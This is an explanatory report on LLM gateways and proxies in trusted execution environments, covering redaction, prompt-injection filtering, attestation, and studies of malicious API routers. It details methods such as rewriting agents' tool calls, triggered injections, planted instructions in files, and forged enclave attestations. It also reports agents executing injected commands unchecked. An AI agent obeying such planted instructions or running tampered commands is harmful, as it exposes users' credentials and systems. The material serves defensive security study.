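# Inspecting LLM traffic inside trusted execution environments: what redaction and prompt-injection filtering can and cannot guarantee

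## What an inspecting proxy is and whom it is meant to protect against

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program that works in a loop. It sends a task to a language model, carries out the actions in the model's reply, and sends back the results. The agent usually runs on a developer's or company's own machine, while the model runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. An inspecting proxy is a service between the two that reads their traffic and may block, edit or log it. Companies use one to keep passwords out of prompts and to catch text that would hijack the agent.

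Whoever runs the proxy can read everything the agent sends, so some services run it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a region of the processor whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. A TEE can establish which program handled the data and who could not see it, but not whether that program recognises every password and malicious instruction.

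### One request, from agent to provider and back

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows what a proxy sees when a developer types "fix the failing build" into a coding agent. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to an LLM gateway* uses the word "gateway" for a proxy that an organisation runs between the agent and the provider. Setting a single variable, ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, points Claude Code at the gateway, and the developer signs in with a credential from the organisation. According to Anthropic, the gateway holds the provider's key and forwards it upstream, so the key does not need to be on the developer's machine.

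The agent's request is structured text containing the developer's prompt, the definitions of the tools the model may call (run a shell command, edit a file), and the results of earlier tool calls. Tool results are the hardest part to predict. If the agent opened a configuration file to find out why the build fails, the next request includes everything in that file, including any database password.

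The agent sends all of this over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind https addresses. TLS protects a connection between two endpoints, and the proxy is one of them because the developer entered its address. The agent therefore encrypts for the proxy, which decrypts the request without having to break the encryption. The proxy then opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. Between the two connections, the prompt, tool definitions, tool results, any credentials they contain and the whole reply sit in the proxy's memory as plaintext.

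An inspecting proxy works in that gap. 1claw's *Shroud*, a commercial proxy that uses a TEE, first strips invisible characters from the request. It then masks secrets that the customer keeps in 1claw's vault, looks for other credentials and personal data, and scores the text for signs of an attack. If the request passes, Shroud attaches the provider's key and forwards it. The provider decrypts the request, runs the model, and returns text and a tool call, here `npm install lodash`, which installs a common JavaScript package. Shroud also checks the response, including for links that could carry data out. The agent then runs the command with the developer's permissions, and the output goes into the next request.

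A few messages skip the proxy. For example, Claude Code contacts Anthropic's servers directly to check whether its "fast mode" is available, and Anthropic notes that this check never appears in a gateway's logs.

### What operators have done from this position

The best evidence that operators abuse this access comes from LLM API routers, which are proxies that offer several providers' models behind one address, often at a discount or in places where the provider does not sell directly. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) describes two basic attacks open to a router's operator. The operator can rewrite a tool call on its way back to the agent, replacing `npm install lodash` with a different command, or copy secrets on their way out. The rewrite may change only the package name, to a misspelling the operator has registered in advance, and the operator can set it to happen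 only when some trigger occurs.

Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens by buying access to 28 paid routers, from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collecting 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers registered an account on each router and ran a sandboxed coding agent through it on tasks that require shell commands, package installs and file edits. They executed every returned tool call while the sandbox monitored network connections, file changes and odd processes. A separate analysis agent then sorted the flagged cases into benign, potentially malicious and confirmed malicious.

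Nine routers, one paid and eight free, injected malicious code. A router counted only if it had turned a tool call into a command or dependency under an attacker's control. The researchers also planted canary credentials, which are keys to Amazon's cloud service that exist only to reveal when someone uses them. Keys that had passed through 17 of the routers, all free, were later used. One free router drained an Ethereum wallet whose private key the researchers had exposed to it, and they lost less than $50.

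These counts are probably too low for the routers in the sample. Two of the free routers hid their injections. One behaved properly for the first 50 requests, and the other injected only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval on projects written in Rust or Go. A tester who stopped after ten requests would pass both. A canary detects a stolen key only if the operator uses it, so the counts also miss operators who only store keys. However, most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and Liu and colleagues left out enterprise services, so the figures are weak evidence about the gateway a large company runs for its own staff.

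An honest operator is not enough either. Requests often pass through several routers, and the client chooses only the first, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoy relays, which received about two billion tokens (fragments of words) of other people's traffic. This traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and in 401 of those sessions the agent was already executing commands without asking anyone. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into an update of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router. Operators who simply installed the update gave the attackers access to every request and response on the affected systems.

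*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer measurement, found less. It tested 20 relays that offer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had expressly disabled them, but the tool was a dummy and 24 of the 30 calls came from one relay. No relay returned such calls in a second round 11 to 18 days later. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests, which could mean that they added hidden instructions or just counted tokens oddly.

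Averaging the two studies would be a mistake. Wu and colleagues sent harmless single requests without credentials and never executed the responses, so their tests would have missed an operator who waits for an unattended agent or a key worth stealing before attacking. They also included only operators with an English-language site that accepted cards or PayPal.

Neither study shows what a tampered reply does to a working agent. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this in July in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* They recorded a clean run of an agent on a real programming task, then replayed the provider's recorded answers through their own router and altered only one. Because everything else stayed fixed, any change in behaviour came from the alteration. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand and tried each on three tasks, for 1,200 runs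 per configuration. The four agents tested were Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode.

The router altered the provider's answers at four levels of sophistication. At the first, it replaced the answer outright. At the second, it added a malicious call to the genuine ones, and at the third, it also rewrote the surrounding explanation to match that call. At the fourth, it generated a new answer, drawing each token from a blend of two runs of the same model, with three quarters of the weight on a run whose instructions included the attack and one quarter on a run given only the task. The resulting text reads smoothly, with no visible break where a reviewer could spot an insertion.

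No agent blocked any injected call, at any grade. Stricter permission settings made no difference. Claude Code's plan mode is meant to be read-only, but it enforces this through the prompt, so a call that the router adds afterwards still runs. When an agent asks a second model to review a command, that request goes through the same router. The developer would have had little to notice, since the task completion rate fell by one to seven percentage points, depending on the model.

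Fu and colleagues then added two checks from outside. An allowlist of approved domains and packages stopped 31 to 44 per cent of the malicious calls, which is unsurprising given that a quarter of those calls just wrote buggy code. Review by a separate model, over a connection that avoided the router, stopped 39 to 64 per cent. Both checks also blocked legitimate work. The study used only three tasks, with one run for each combination, and left out the setting in which a person approves every command. It still shows convincingly that agents execute whatever arrives in the right format.

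### What an enclave changes

The enclave is meant to protect against this operator. The untrusted machine, together with whoever runs it, is usually called the host, and on an ordinary server the host can read any program's memory. A processor that supports enclaves blocks even the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, from accessing one region of memory, the enclave. The agent's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, so the host handles only ciphertext.

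Isolation alone would not help much, because the operator could load a program that copies every password to a file. The platform therefore computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the exact program image in the enclave. Changing one byte of the program changes the hash. Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of that measurement, which a remote client can check before it sends anything. All the code and hardware that must be correct for the guarantee to hold is called the trusted computing base. It includes the processor, the program in the enclave, and the client software that checks the attestation.

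Attestation identifies the code that is running but does not show whether that code has flaws. In August 2026, for example, LiteLLM's maintainers disclosed a flaw that, Crosley reports, let any user with a login make the proxy send its provider keys to an address the user chose. The same release running inside an enclave would have had the same flaw, and its attestation signature would still have been valid.

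One way to limit that risk is to have the enclave do almost nothing. A faithful relay gives the client a clear guarantee that it passes on every byte of the request and response unchanged. Xie and colleagues built one called AEGIS, whose trusted path is 851 lines long, short enough for someone to read. In their tests, it blocked all four kinds of attack that worked against an ordinary router: rewritten commands, swapped packages, triggered rewrites and stolen credentials.

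An inspecting proxy cannot provide that guarantee, because its purpose is to change some of the bytes. Its measurement shows that a particular filter ran on the traffic, but not that the filter caught what it should have or made the right edits. The filter also adds code to the trusted computing base.

In exchange, the client gets protection against people other than the operator. Redaction replaces a sensitive string, such as a password, with a placeholder before the proxy forwards the text, so the provider never receives the original string. Injection filters look for prompt injection, which Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes as crafted input that overrides a model's original instructions. In direct injection, the user types this input, for example by telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions. In indirect injection, the input arrives in a document, a web page or a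 tool result. The developer who wanted a working build might have an agent that reads a package's help file, and that file might contain a line telling the agent to upload the project's keys.

Prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instruction. The router attacks above may look similar, but a router's operator can edit the answer after the model has produced it. This is why Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, find that such tampering bypasses defences that look for suspicious content. They propose that providers sign their responses so that an agent could detect the edit, but a signature would not stop the operator from copying a password from the request.

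### Four parties one might distrust

Much confusion about these products comes from calling them "secure" without saying against whom. There are at least four possible adversaries, and a mechanism that protects against one adversary does not replace one that protects against another.

| Party | What it might do | Mechanism that addresses it | Does the enclave stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy's operator, or an intruder on the host | Read, store or rewrite the traffic | Enclave with remote attestation | Yes, if the hardware and the attested code are sound |
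| The provider | Read and keep whatever the proxy forwards | Redaction before forwarding | No |
| The author of outside content | Plant instructions in a page, file or tool result | Injection filters; fixed limits on tools and destinations | No |
| The agent or its user | Leak a secret, run a harmful command, overspend | Fixed rules on credentials, tools and budgets; logs for later review | No |

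The enclave still helps somewhat with the lower three rows. An operator cannot quietly replace the filter with a weaker one, because the measurement would change and a client that checks it would refuse to connect. But a matching measurement only means that the published filter ran, with whatever gaps it has.

Buyers most easily misread the provider's row. The request travels from the enclave over an ordinary encrypted connection to the provider, whose servers decrypt it to run the model. Xie and colleagues explicitly assume that both the provider and the model are honest. Redaction withholds only the strings that the filter recognises, and it cannot remove material the task depends on, such as the code when a model is asked to fix a build. The enclave therefore does nothing to stop the provider from reading a company's unreleased source code, and redaction helps only a little.

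The enclave does not protect against hostile outside content, since it carries the poisoned help file to the model as safely as it carries everything else. Filters may catch the planted line. If they miss it, the risk depends on whether the agent has the means to do harm. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* argues that telling an agent in its prompt to stay away from production systems does not enforce the restriction, because an attacker can use the same channel. It argues that limits should be enforced at the points where tool calls and network packets pass.

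That argument also covers the agent and its user, who can cause harm without being malicious. A model can produce a destructive command without an attacker's involvement, and a hurried developer can paste a live key into a prompt. The proxy helps by withholding the provider's key from the agent, so the agent cannot leak it. Shroud can also restrict each agent to particular models, a number of requests per minute and a daily budget in dollars.

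## How a client verifies the proxy, and what the check proves

Before an agent sends anything through an enclave, its owner needs to know what the proxy's program does, that a genuine enclave is running exactly that program, and that the agent's connection ends inside that enclave. An attestation alone proves only the second point. AEGIS, a faithful relay built by Xie and colleagues, comes with a procedure for checking all three. A relay is easier to verify than an inspecting proxy, so the procedure also shows where verifying an inspecting proxy becomes difficult.

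### From source code to a pinned measurement

Before clients can verify a release, the operator builds the enclave image from source code by a fixed recipe, computes the measurement, and signs a manifest listing the source, the recipe and the measurement. It then publishes the manifest in an append-only log, where anyone can detect a later change to an old entry.

Each client then audits the release. It checks the operator's signature and confirms that the manifest is in the log and that the log extends the version the client last saw. A person or a coding agent reads the source to check that the program only relays. The client then rebuilds the image by the same recipe. If the rebuilt image's measurement matches the one in the manifest, the client pins that measurement, meaning it stores the value and accepts no other.

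The rebuild gives the measurement its meaning. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a program's hash as "just an identifier, not a semantic guarantee". A client that cannot compute the hash from source knows only that a program with that hash is running, and has to trust the vendor about what the program does. Rebuilding works only if the same source always produces the same bytes, which is hard to achieve in a large system. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the enclaves that Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries, and found that full reproducibility was still a challenge after Meta had fixed the most serious findings (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

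The log guards against a proxy operator that serves a clean build to most clients and a different build to one target. The target's client would refuse a manifest that is missing from the log, so the proxy operator would have to publish the bad build publicly. A dishonest log operator could still show different clients different versions of the log. No single client can detect that, so AEGIS relies on outside monitors who compare the versions they receive.

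Some vendors will not publish their source code, and a company that sells injection filters has an obvious reason to keep its rules private. For these vendors, Imamura proposes two further enclaves, both running public code. One builds the program from the secret source and certifies the resulting measurement. The other runs audit tools on the same source and certifies their results. Both certificates contain the hash of the source, so a client can link the running program to the audit results without seeing the source itself. Because a vendor could run many audits and show only the good results, Imamura advises clients to specify in advance which audits they require. The prototype ran one tool, a scanner for security mistakes in Python code.

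### Tying the attestation to the live connection

After pinning a measurement, the client must still check that the program it is connected to has that measurement. In AEGIS, a small program on the client's machine, called the sidecar, does this at the start of each session. It opens a TLS connection to the proxy and sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The enclave returns an attestation that contains its measurement, the nonce and a hash of its TLS certificate. AEGIS runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so Amazon signs the attestation.

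The sidecar checks the signature and confirms that the enclave is not in debug mode, in which the attestation would carry zeros instead of a real measurement. It then compares the measurement with the pinned one, the nonce with the one it sent, and the certificate hash with the certificate on this connection. It sends the prompt and the client's gateway credential only if every check passes.

The nonce, a random value from the client, prevents an attacker from reusing an old attestation. When Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's system before launch, the attestation contained neither a nonce nor a timestamp. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its attestation and TLS keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and presented the old attestation indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including the random value from the client's TLS handshake in every attestation.

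The certificate hash prevents a relay attack, which a nonce alone does not. In this attack, the attacker sits between the client and the genuine enclave and passes the client's nonce to the enclave. The enclave returns a fresh, correctly signed attestation, which the attacker passes back to the client. The measurement and nonce are correct, but the client's encrypted connection ends at the attacker. *TEE Anchor* (2026) therefore classes designs that bind only a nonce as weak. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the outcome an endpoint-substitution relay and notes that the victim may not notice it, because the attacker can forward each request to the real service and return the correct answer.

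Xie and colleagues tested whether each check is necessary by modelling the protocol in ProVerif and removing one check at a time. ProVerif searches for attacks, assuming that the cryptography is unbreakable. Without the binding to the connection's key, it could no longer prove that the prompt stays secret. Without the nonce, it could still prove secrecy, but not that nobody can reuse an old attestation. This result understates the nonce's importance, because keys never leak in the model, and the WhatsApp attack starts with a leaked key.

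A certificate key is also reusable, and Gu and colleagues show that an attacker who steals one can obtain a fresh attestation from the genuine enclave and still pose as it. AEGIS limits the damage because its enclave writes nothing to disk and clients verify again when a restart produces a new certificate. TLSLatch, a system by Gu and colleagues, goes further by attesting the temporary key that a server generates for each connection. It holds back the client's outgoing traffic until the check succeeds, and it requires no changes to existing applications.

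### Checking before sending or afterwards

Some attested gateways take the prompt first and return a signed receipt that the client can check later. Xie and colleagues reject this order because, if the check fails, the client has already given its password to an unknown program and can only change the password.

Checking the response late is also a problem. Models send their answers in pieces, and a coding agent may act on a tool call before the rest arrives. A signature over the whole answer comes at the end, possibly after the agent has run a tampered command. AEGIS sends every piece through the verified connection, so the host cannot alter any of them.

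OpenGradient is an open-source project that routes requests to several providers from inside an enclave. Its private service now verifies the enclave before the client sends a prompt, so it no longer fits Xie and colleagues' classification of OpenGradient's gateway as one that verifies afterwards. According to OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference*, the client looks up a running enclave in a blockchain registry, then encrypts the prompt to that enclave's public key. The registry admits an enclave only if its attestation is valid and its measurement is on an approved list. The private key never leaves the enclave, so a machine that the registry has not admitted could not read the prompt. The client also checks a signature on the answer. OpenGradient's Python library holds back a streamed answer until that check is complete, which avoids the problem of early tool calls but loses the speed of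 streaming.

The remaining difference is who checks the enclave and when. OpenGradient's registry checks it once, on admission, against a list an administrator maintains, whereas an AEGIS client checks it in every session against an image the client has built. An OpenGradient customer can narrow this gap by pinning an expected measurement, which makes the client software refuse any gateway whose measurement differs.

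In other services, too, the client runs the check before it sends a request. In Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the phone compares the enclave's measurements with a ledger kept by a third party. Phala's *Private AI Gateway* (2026), a vendor's description of its own product, describes a client that verifies the gateway and then either pins its TLS key or encrypts the sensitive fields to a key from the attestation.

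### What the relay guarantees

Once the sidecar has released a request, the enclave decrypts it and queries the host for the account to bill. The host returns the provider's key and a few names, including the destination's, but cannot supply an address. The enclave looks up the destination name in a table inside the measured image and rejects any unlisted name. It then swaps the client's credential for the provider's key, forwards the body unchanged, and returns the response piece by piece. Afterwards, it reports token counts to the host for billing. The enclave passes on an end-of-response marker only if the provider sent one, so the client can tell when the host has cut a response short.

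Xie and colleagues call a program Q faithful when three conditions all hold:

Faithful(Q) = NonInt(Q, L) ∧ Verbatim(Q) ∧ DestPolicy(Q, Δ)

NonInt (non-interference) requires that everything the host can observe depends only on L, a fixed list of permitted leaks. The list includes the length and timing of the request and response, the pacing of the stream, and whether the request succeeded or needed a retry. The host also sees the client's gateway credential, the account, the provider and its network address, the sizes of the encrypted records, and the number of tokens. Verbatim requires the program to forward the request and response bodies byte for byte. DestPolicy allows plaintext to go only to destinations in Δ, the table in the image.

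Xie and colleagues prove that, if the program is faithful, an operator could read the body, alter it or send it elsewhere only by getting past the enclave's isolation, forging an attestation, making the enclave misexecute its program, or breaking one of the two encrypted connections. The host can still make requests fail. The proof also assumes that the public authorities that issue website certificates can be trusted, because the enclave would accept a false certificate for a provider's address.

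The proof assumes faithfulness. The evidence for it comes from testing and reading the source code, and a machine-checked proof of non-interference is still future work. A mistake in the audit would therefore undermine every conclusion that depends on faithfulness.

### How AEGIS performed in tests

AEGIS's success against the four router attacks follows almost directly from its design, because a host that holds only ciphertext has no plaintext tool call to rewrite or password to copy. The more informative tests checked whether the host still had any influence.

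In one test, Xie and colleagues listed all eighteen fields that pass between the enclave and the host. None can carry part of the body or name an address. The host can choose among three valid destinations in the table, which amounts to log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits per request. In another test, the host named a different model from the one the client requested, and the request went out unchanged. When Xie and colleagues switched the certificate after verification, the connection failed before the new endpoint handled any request.

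Xie and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary user could audit the code with a coding agent. They planted ten faults in a small version of the relay, each of which broke one of its rules. Claude Code found all ten. Codex found eight. It missed a mismatch between a destination's host and path, and a fault that let the host control the model named in the body. Neither agent reported a fault in the clean version. The result is encouraging but narrow, as the researchers acknowledge. A hostile author would try to disguise a fault, perhaps by spreading it over several files. The audit also has to run over a connection that avoids the router under review, since a router that can rewrite answers could change the audit's result.

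The trusted computing base includes the relay's 851 lines, which sit in five files, as well as the base image, the compiler and the toolkit that connects the enclave to the network. Xie and colleagues argue that many projects share the last three, so the community needs to audit each version only once.

AEGIS adds a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay running as an ordinary process adds 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave boundary accounts for 2.0. The delay grows with the size of the request, to 52 milliseconds at one megabyte and 183 at four. Opening a verified session adds a one-time delay of 12 milliseconds. Requests to real providers took about a second, so few users would notice the difference.

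### What changes when the proxy edits the traffic

An inspecting proxy that redacts text gives up the Verbatim condition by design, so its attestation cannot show that its edits were right. A better audit would not fix this. An auditor can check that a relay's output equals its input, but there is no comparable test for a filter, because whether a string is a password or a sentence is an attack depends on context. A filter can therefore work exactly as documented and still miss a password.

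Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran an agent and a safety filter inside a Nitro enclave, which signed an attestation for each answer. The user could then confirm that the published filter had processed that answer. The check caught every attempt to alter the filter's code, the attestation or the answer. However, one of the filters they used, Meta's Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples in a test set of chatbot conversations, and only 59 per cent of what it flagged was unsafe. The attestation would have been equally valid for the 46 per cent it missed. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

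Their setup had another weakness that an inspecting proxy could easily share. The enclave's program called Llama Guard through an outside service rather than running it inside the enclave, so the attestation covered the program but not the model. A buyer should therefore ask where a proxy's classifier runs as well as whether the proxy has an enclave.

Public auditing also helps attackers. A client can rebuild and check a filter only if the vendor publishes it, and attackers can then test attacks on their own copy. A proxy that relays traffic unchanged does not have this problem, because it makes no judgement that a cleverly worded prompt could fool.

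An editing proxy also needs more code. Xie and colleagues counted 1,236 lines in AEGIS and 10,434 in the OpenGradient gateway, using a broader count than the one that gives 851. The gateway's extra code includes provider selection and payments, so the comparison does not measure how much code filtering adds, but it does show how quickly a service grows beyond what one customer could read. Shroud, 1claw's inspecting proxy, has twenty inspection layers. If their rules are part of the image, every improvement to a rule changes the measurement and requires a new audit.

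Xie and colleagues also object that rewriting can break tool calls, though they do not test this. Suppose an agent reads a configuration file and the proxy replaces the database password with a label before the text reaches the model. The model then calls a tool to edit that line, quoting it with the label. The edit fails because the quoted text is not in the file. If the model rewrites the whole file instead, the label overwrites the real password. Some proxies, such as a research system called Portcullis, reduce this risk by restoring the original values in the model's output.

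The objection applies to editing but not to every kind of inspection. A proxy could read each request and either refuse it or forward it unchanged. The client would keep a useful part of the relay's guarantee, since any request that got through would be exactly what the client had sent. This would cause more interruptions than editing, because a single password would block an entire long request.

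### Settings that can change without changing the measurement

Much of a filter's behaviour depends on settings that it loads after it starts, and a measurement of the program image does not cover them. Shroud, for example, scores each request from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles prompt injection, and blocks the request if the score exceeds a threshold. According to 1claw, the proxy receives this threshold, along with the agent's other settings, in a token that 1claw's vault issues when the agent signs in.

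Suppose a client has verified the proxy's measurement, and someone with access to the customer's account then relaxes two settings. The agent signs in again and receives a new token.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Matches the pinned value | Matches the pinned value |
| Injection threshold | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Request that scores 0.8 | Blocked | Forwarded |
| Redaction of vault secrets | On | Off |
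| Database password in a tool result | Replaced with a label | Forwarded to the provider |

If the client verified the proxy again after the change, the check would still pass. 1claw describes the flexibility as an advantage because customers can adjust a filter without redeploying the proxy, and for an honest customer it is. But the protection also depends on whoever can change the settings or issue the tokens.

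The list of secrets raises the same difficulty. Shroud fetches it from the vault every 60 seconds and can redact only what is on it. If the vault returned an empty list, the same measured program would redact nothing. The host carries the enclave's network traffic, so it could also block the refresh without reading anything. The program would then have to stop or continue with an old list.

Settings left out of the measurement can do more harm than a weak filter. WhatsApp's enclaves loaded a configuration file after the measurement, and Trail of Bits found that a malicious insider at Meta could use it to set LD_PRELOAD, a Linux variable that makes programs load extra code when they start. The attacker's code would have run inside the enclave with access to every message, and the attestation would still have been valid. The measurement also left out the tables that describe a machine's hardware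 to its operating system, so a hostile host could have used them to add a fake device with access to the enclave's memory.

Measuring everything is impractical. If every refresh of Shroud's secret list required a new image, there would be 1,440 measurements a day, and clients could not rebuild the image without knowing the secrets in it. AEGIS does not measure everything either. Xie and colleagues have for now left out a check that would recognise each provider by its exact TLS key. The check would defeat false certificates, but whenever a provider changed its key, requests would fail until the operator published a new image.

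A better approach is to measure the settings separately from the program. Imamura describes how Confidential Containers, an open-source system for running packaged software in enclaves, does this. When the enclave starts, the host places the hash of a policy file in a special field, which the hardware includes in the attestation. A program inside the enclave rejects any policy file with a different hash. By checking the program's measurement and the policy's hash, the client learns which program and policy are in use. A proxy could keep its thresholds and rules in such a file, and a customer who changed a threshold would then see a new policy hash but the same program measurement. Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* describes a commercial service that starts its proxy and other programs from an attested configuration. Jin and colleagues put the filter's configuration in the measured image.

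For secrets that change by the minute, the measured program could instead contain the customer's public key and accept only a recent list of secrets that the customer has signed. The client would then know who controls the list, but not what is on it.

Settings that must stay adjustable can also have fixed limits. Shroud blocks any request that scores above 0.9, whatever the customer's threshold, and always strips invisible characters. If those rules are in the measured code, a client can rely on them without knowing the current settings. Similarly, Meta's enclaves now reject environment variables with dangerous names, such as LD_PRELOAD, or unusual characters.

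### Why the agent should not make the decision

All of these checks compare exact values, which ordinary software does well. A client could instead give the attestation to the agent and let its language model decide whether the connection is safe. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how models handle such evidence. Each of ten models played an agent selling an invention, and a buyer asked for the full technical details. The prompt explained that an enclave would keep the conversation secret unless the two sides reached a deal, so evidence of an enclave was a good reason to answer openly. Another model scored how much the seller revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The averages over 2,000 runs were as follows.

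| Evidence the seller received | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that there was no enclave | 0.303 |
| A statement that it was in an enclave | 0.445 |
| The same statement and an attestation check that passed | 0.468 |
| The same statement and an attestation check that failed | 0.091 |

A bare assertion raised disclosure by 0.142, and a successful check added an average of only 0.023. The effect of a successful check varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.237 to 0.640 when the check passed, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.750 to 0.219. A failed check made all ten models more cautious but did not stop disclosure; GPT-5.2 still scored 0.437.

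The attestations were simulated, and a model may hold back for reasons other than distrust. Newer models may weigh the evidence more sensibly. But the main problem would remain even with a more capable model, because an agent that uses a remote model has to send a request before the model can judge anything. If that request goes through the proxy in question, the prompt has already left the client's machine, and a dishonest operator can change "false" to "true" in the result of the check before the model reads it. AEGIS's sidecar avoids both problems because it compares the values on the client's machine and sends nothing until they match.

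## What still leaks or breaks despite the enclave

All of AEGIS's checks assume that only genuine hardware can sign an attestation. In late 2025, two research teams showed that this assumption fails on Intel processors if someone can open the server and attach a cheap device to its memory. Even when the hardware is sound, the host still sees the size and timing of every message, and the proxy sends readable text to the provider.

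### Attacks on the memory bus

An enclave's data is often held in memory chips outside the processor, so the processor encrypts what it writes there. The attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and can monitor or redirect the traffic.

The Battering RAM attack uses an interposer that researchers built for less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of them work. The device makes two addresses lead to the same memory, so an attacker can reach the enclave's data through an address the processor does not guard. Intel and AMD had issued fixes for an earlier version of this trick. According to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on the work, the new device defeats those fixes by creating the second address while the server is running.

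WireTap and TEE.fail, both from Georgia Tech and Purdue, are attacks that observe memory traffic without changing it. They work because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can learn the ciphertexts of a few known values and recognise them later. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this while an Intel processor was signing an attestation. The signing code uses a secret number to choose which table entries to look up. By recognising those entries during a single signature, the researchers recovered the number, and from it a signing key that Intel's verification software trusts.

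| Attack | Platforms affected | Cost of equipment | Forged Intel attestations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | About $50 | Possible, since the attack can expose the signing keys |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Demonstrated |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Demonstrated |

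SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's processors.

The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, and a proxy operator with its own servers has both. The attack requires modest skill. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail.

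### What a forged attestation would do to a proxy

Each Intel processor has its own key, so stealing one lets an attacker impersonate only that processor. However, a client cannot tell from an attestation whether its signing key was stolen (Keysight, 2025). An attacker with one stolen key can therefore produce attestations for any number of fake enclaves.

If a proxy's operator extracts the attestation key from a server in its own office, it can run an ordinary program on an ordinary machine and sign an attestation containing the published proxy's measurement, the client's nonce and the hash of the program's own TLS certificate. Every comparison the client makes will succeed. The public log of releases does not help, because the measurement matches a published release.

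The client would then send its prompts to a program that can read and change everything. Those prompts would still contain their passwords, since redaction happens at the proxy. Impersonating an inspecting proxy can also expose more than impersonating a relay. If the customer's vault gives its list of secrets to any program with a valid attestation, the impostor gets the whole list, including secrets that never appeared in a prompt.

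WireTap demonstrated a theft of this kind on Secret Network, a blockchain that runs in enclaves to keep its data private. The researchers joined its test network with a forged attestation and received the secret seed that the network's enclaves share. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues obtained the network's master key without forging anything, by reading another key directly from an enclave's memory. Protecting the attestation keys alone would therefore not be enough. A proxy's TLS key is held in the same kind of memory, and if a fleet of proxies shared one key, stealing it from one would compromise them all.

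### How the vendors replied

Intel (2025) considers these attacks out of scope. Its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and does not protect against altered or replayed data, so Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) applies the same position to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

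Intel recommends defending against Battering RAM with an integrity mode available on some recent Xeons. This mode detects altered memory, so it would not stop a device that only reads memory traffic. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the encryption, so the affected servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

Chuang and colleagues also bypassed the separate attestation that Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) provide. They presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, then ran a language-model service with no enclave protection. This was possible because the client relied on the forged Intel attestation to know which machine the GPU was in.

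Intel and AMD say that their enclaves do not protect against physical access. A proxy vendor that owns its servers needs that protection if it advertises that even it cannot read the traffic. Defenders of enclaves object that the chip makers never promised such protection, and *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on a forum for blockchain developers, puts the word "attacks" in quotation marks for this reason. The objection is fair to Intel and AMD, but it does not help the proxy vendor's customers.

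### Checking where the machine is

The practical remedy is to keep the enclave in a building where the proxy's operator cannot touch it. Intel advises customers to consider who physically controls a machine, and Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify that their enclaves are in a secure cloud facility. A stricter client could accept only particular processors known to be in such a facility.

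The large cloud companies differ in how much they help with this. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google does not sign the Intel TDX attestations from its cloud, so the engineer could run Google's published firmware in a basement and produce an attestation that looks the same. Google was reportedly working on a fix. Microsoft signs a statement that the machine is in its Azure cloud, but the hardware measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software, and outsiders cannot check that the running copy matches the published source.

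Amazon signs the attestations of its Nitro Enclaves, so a key stolen from an Intel processor is useless against AEGIS. But the engineer notes that Nitro would not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

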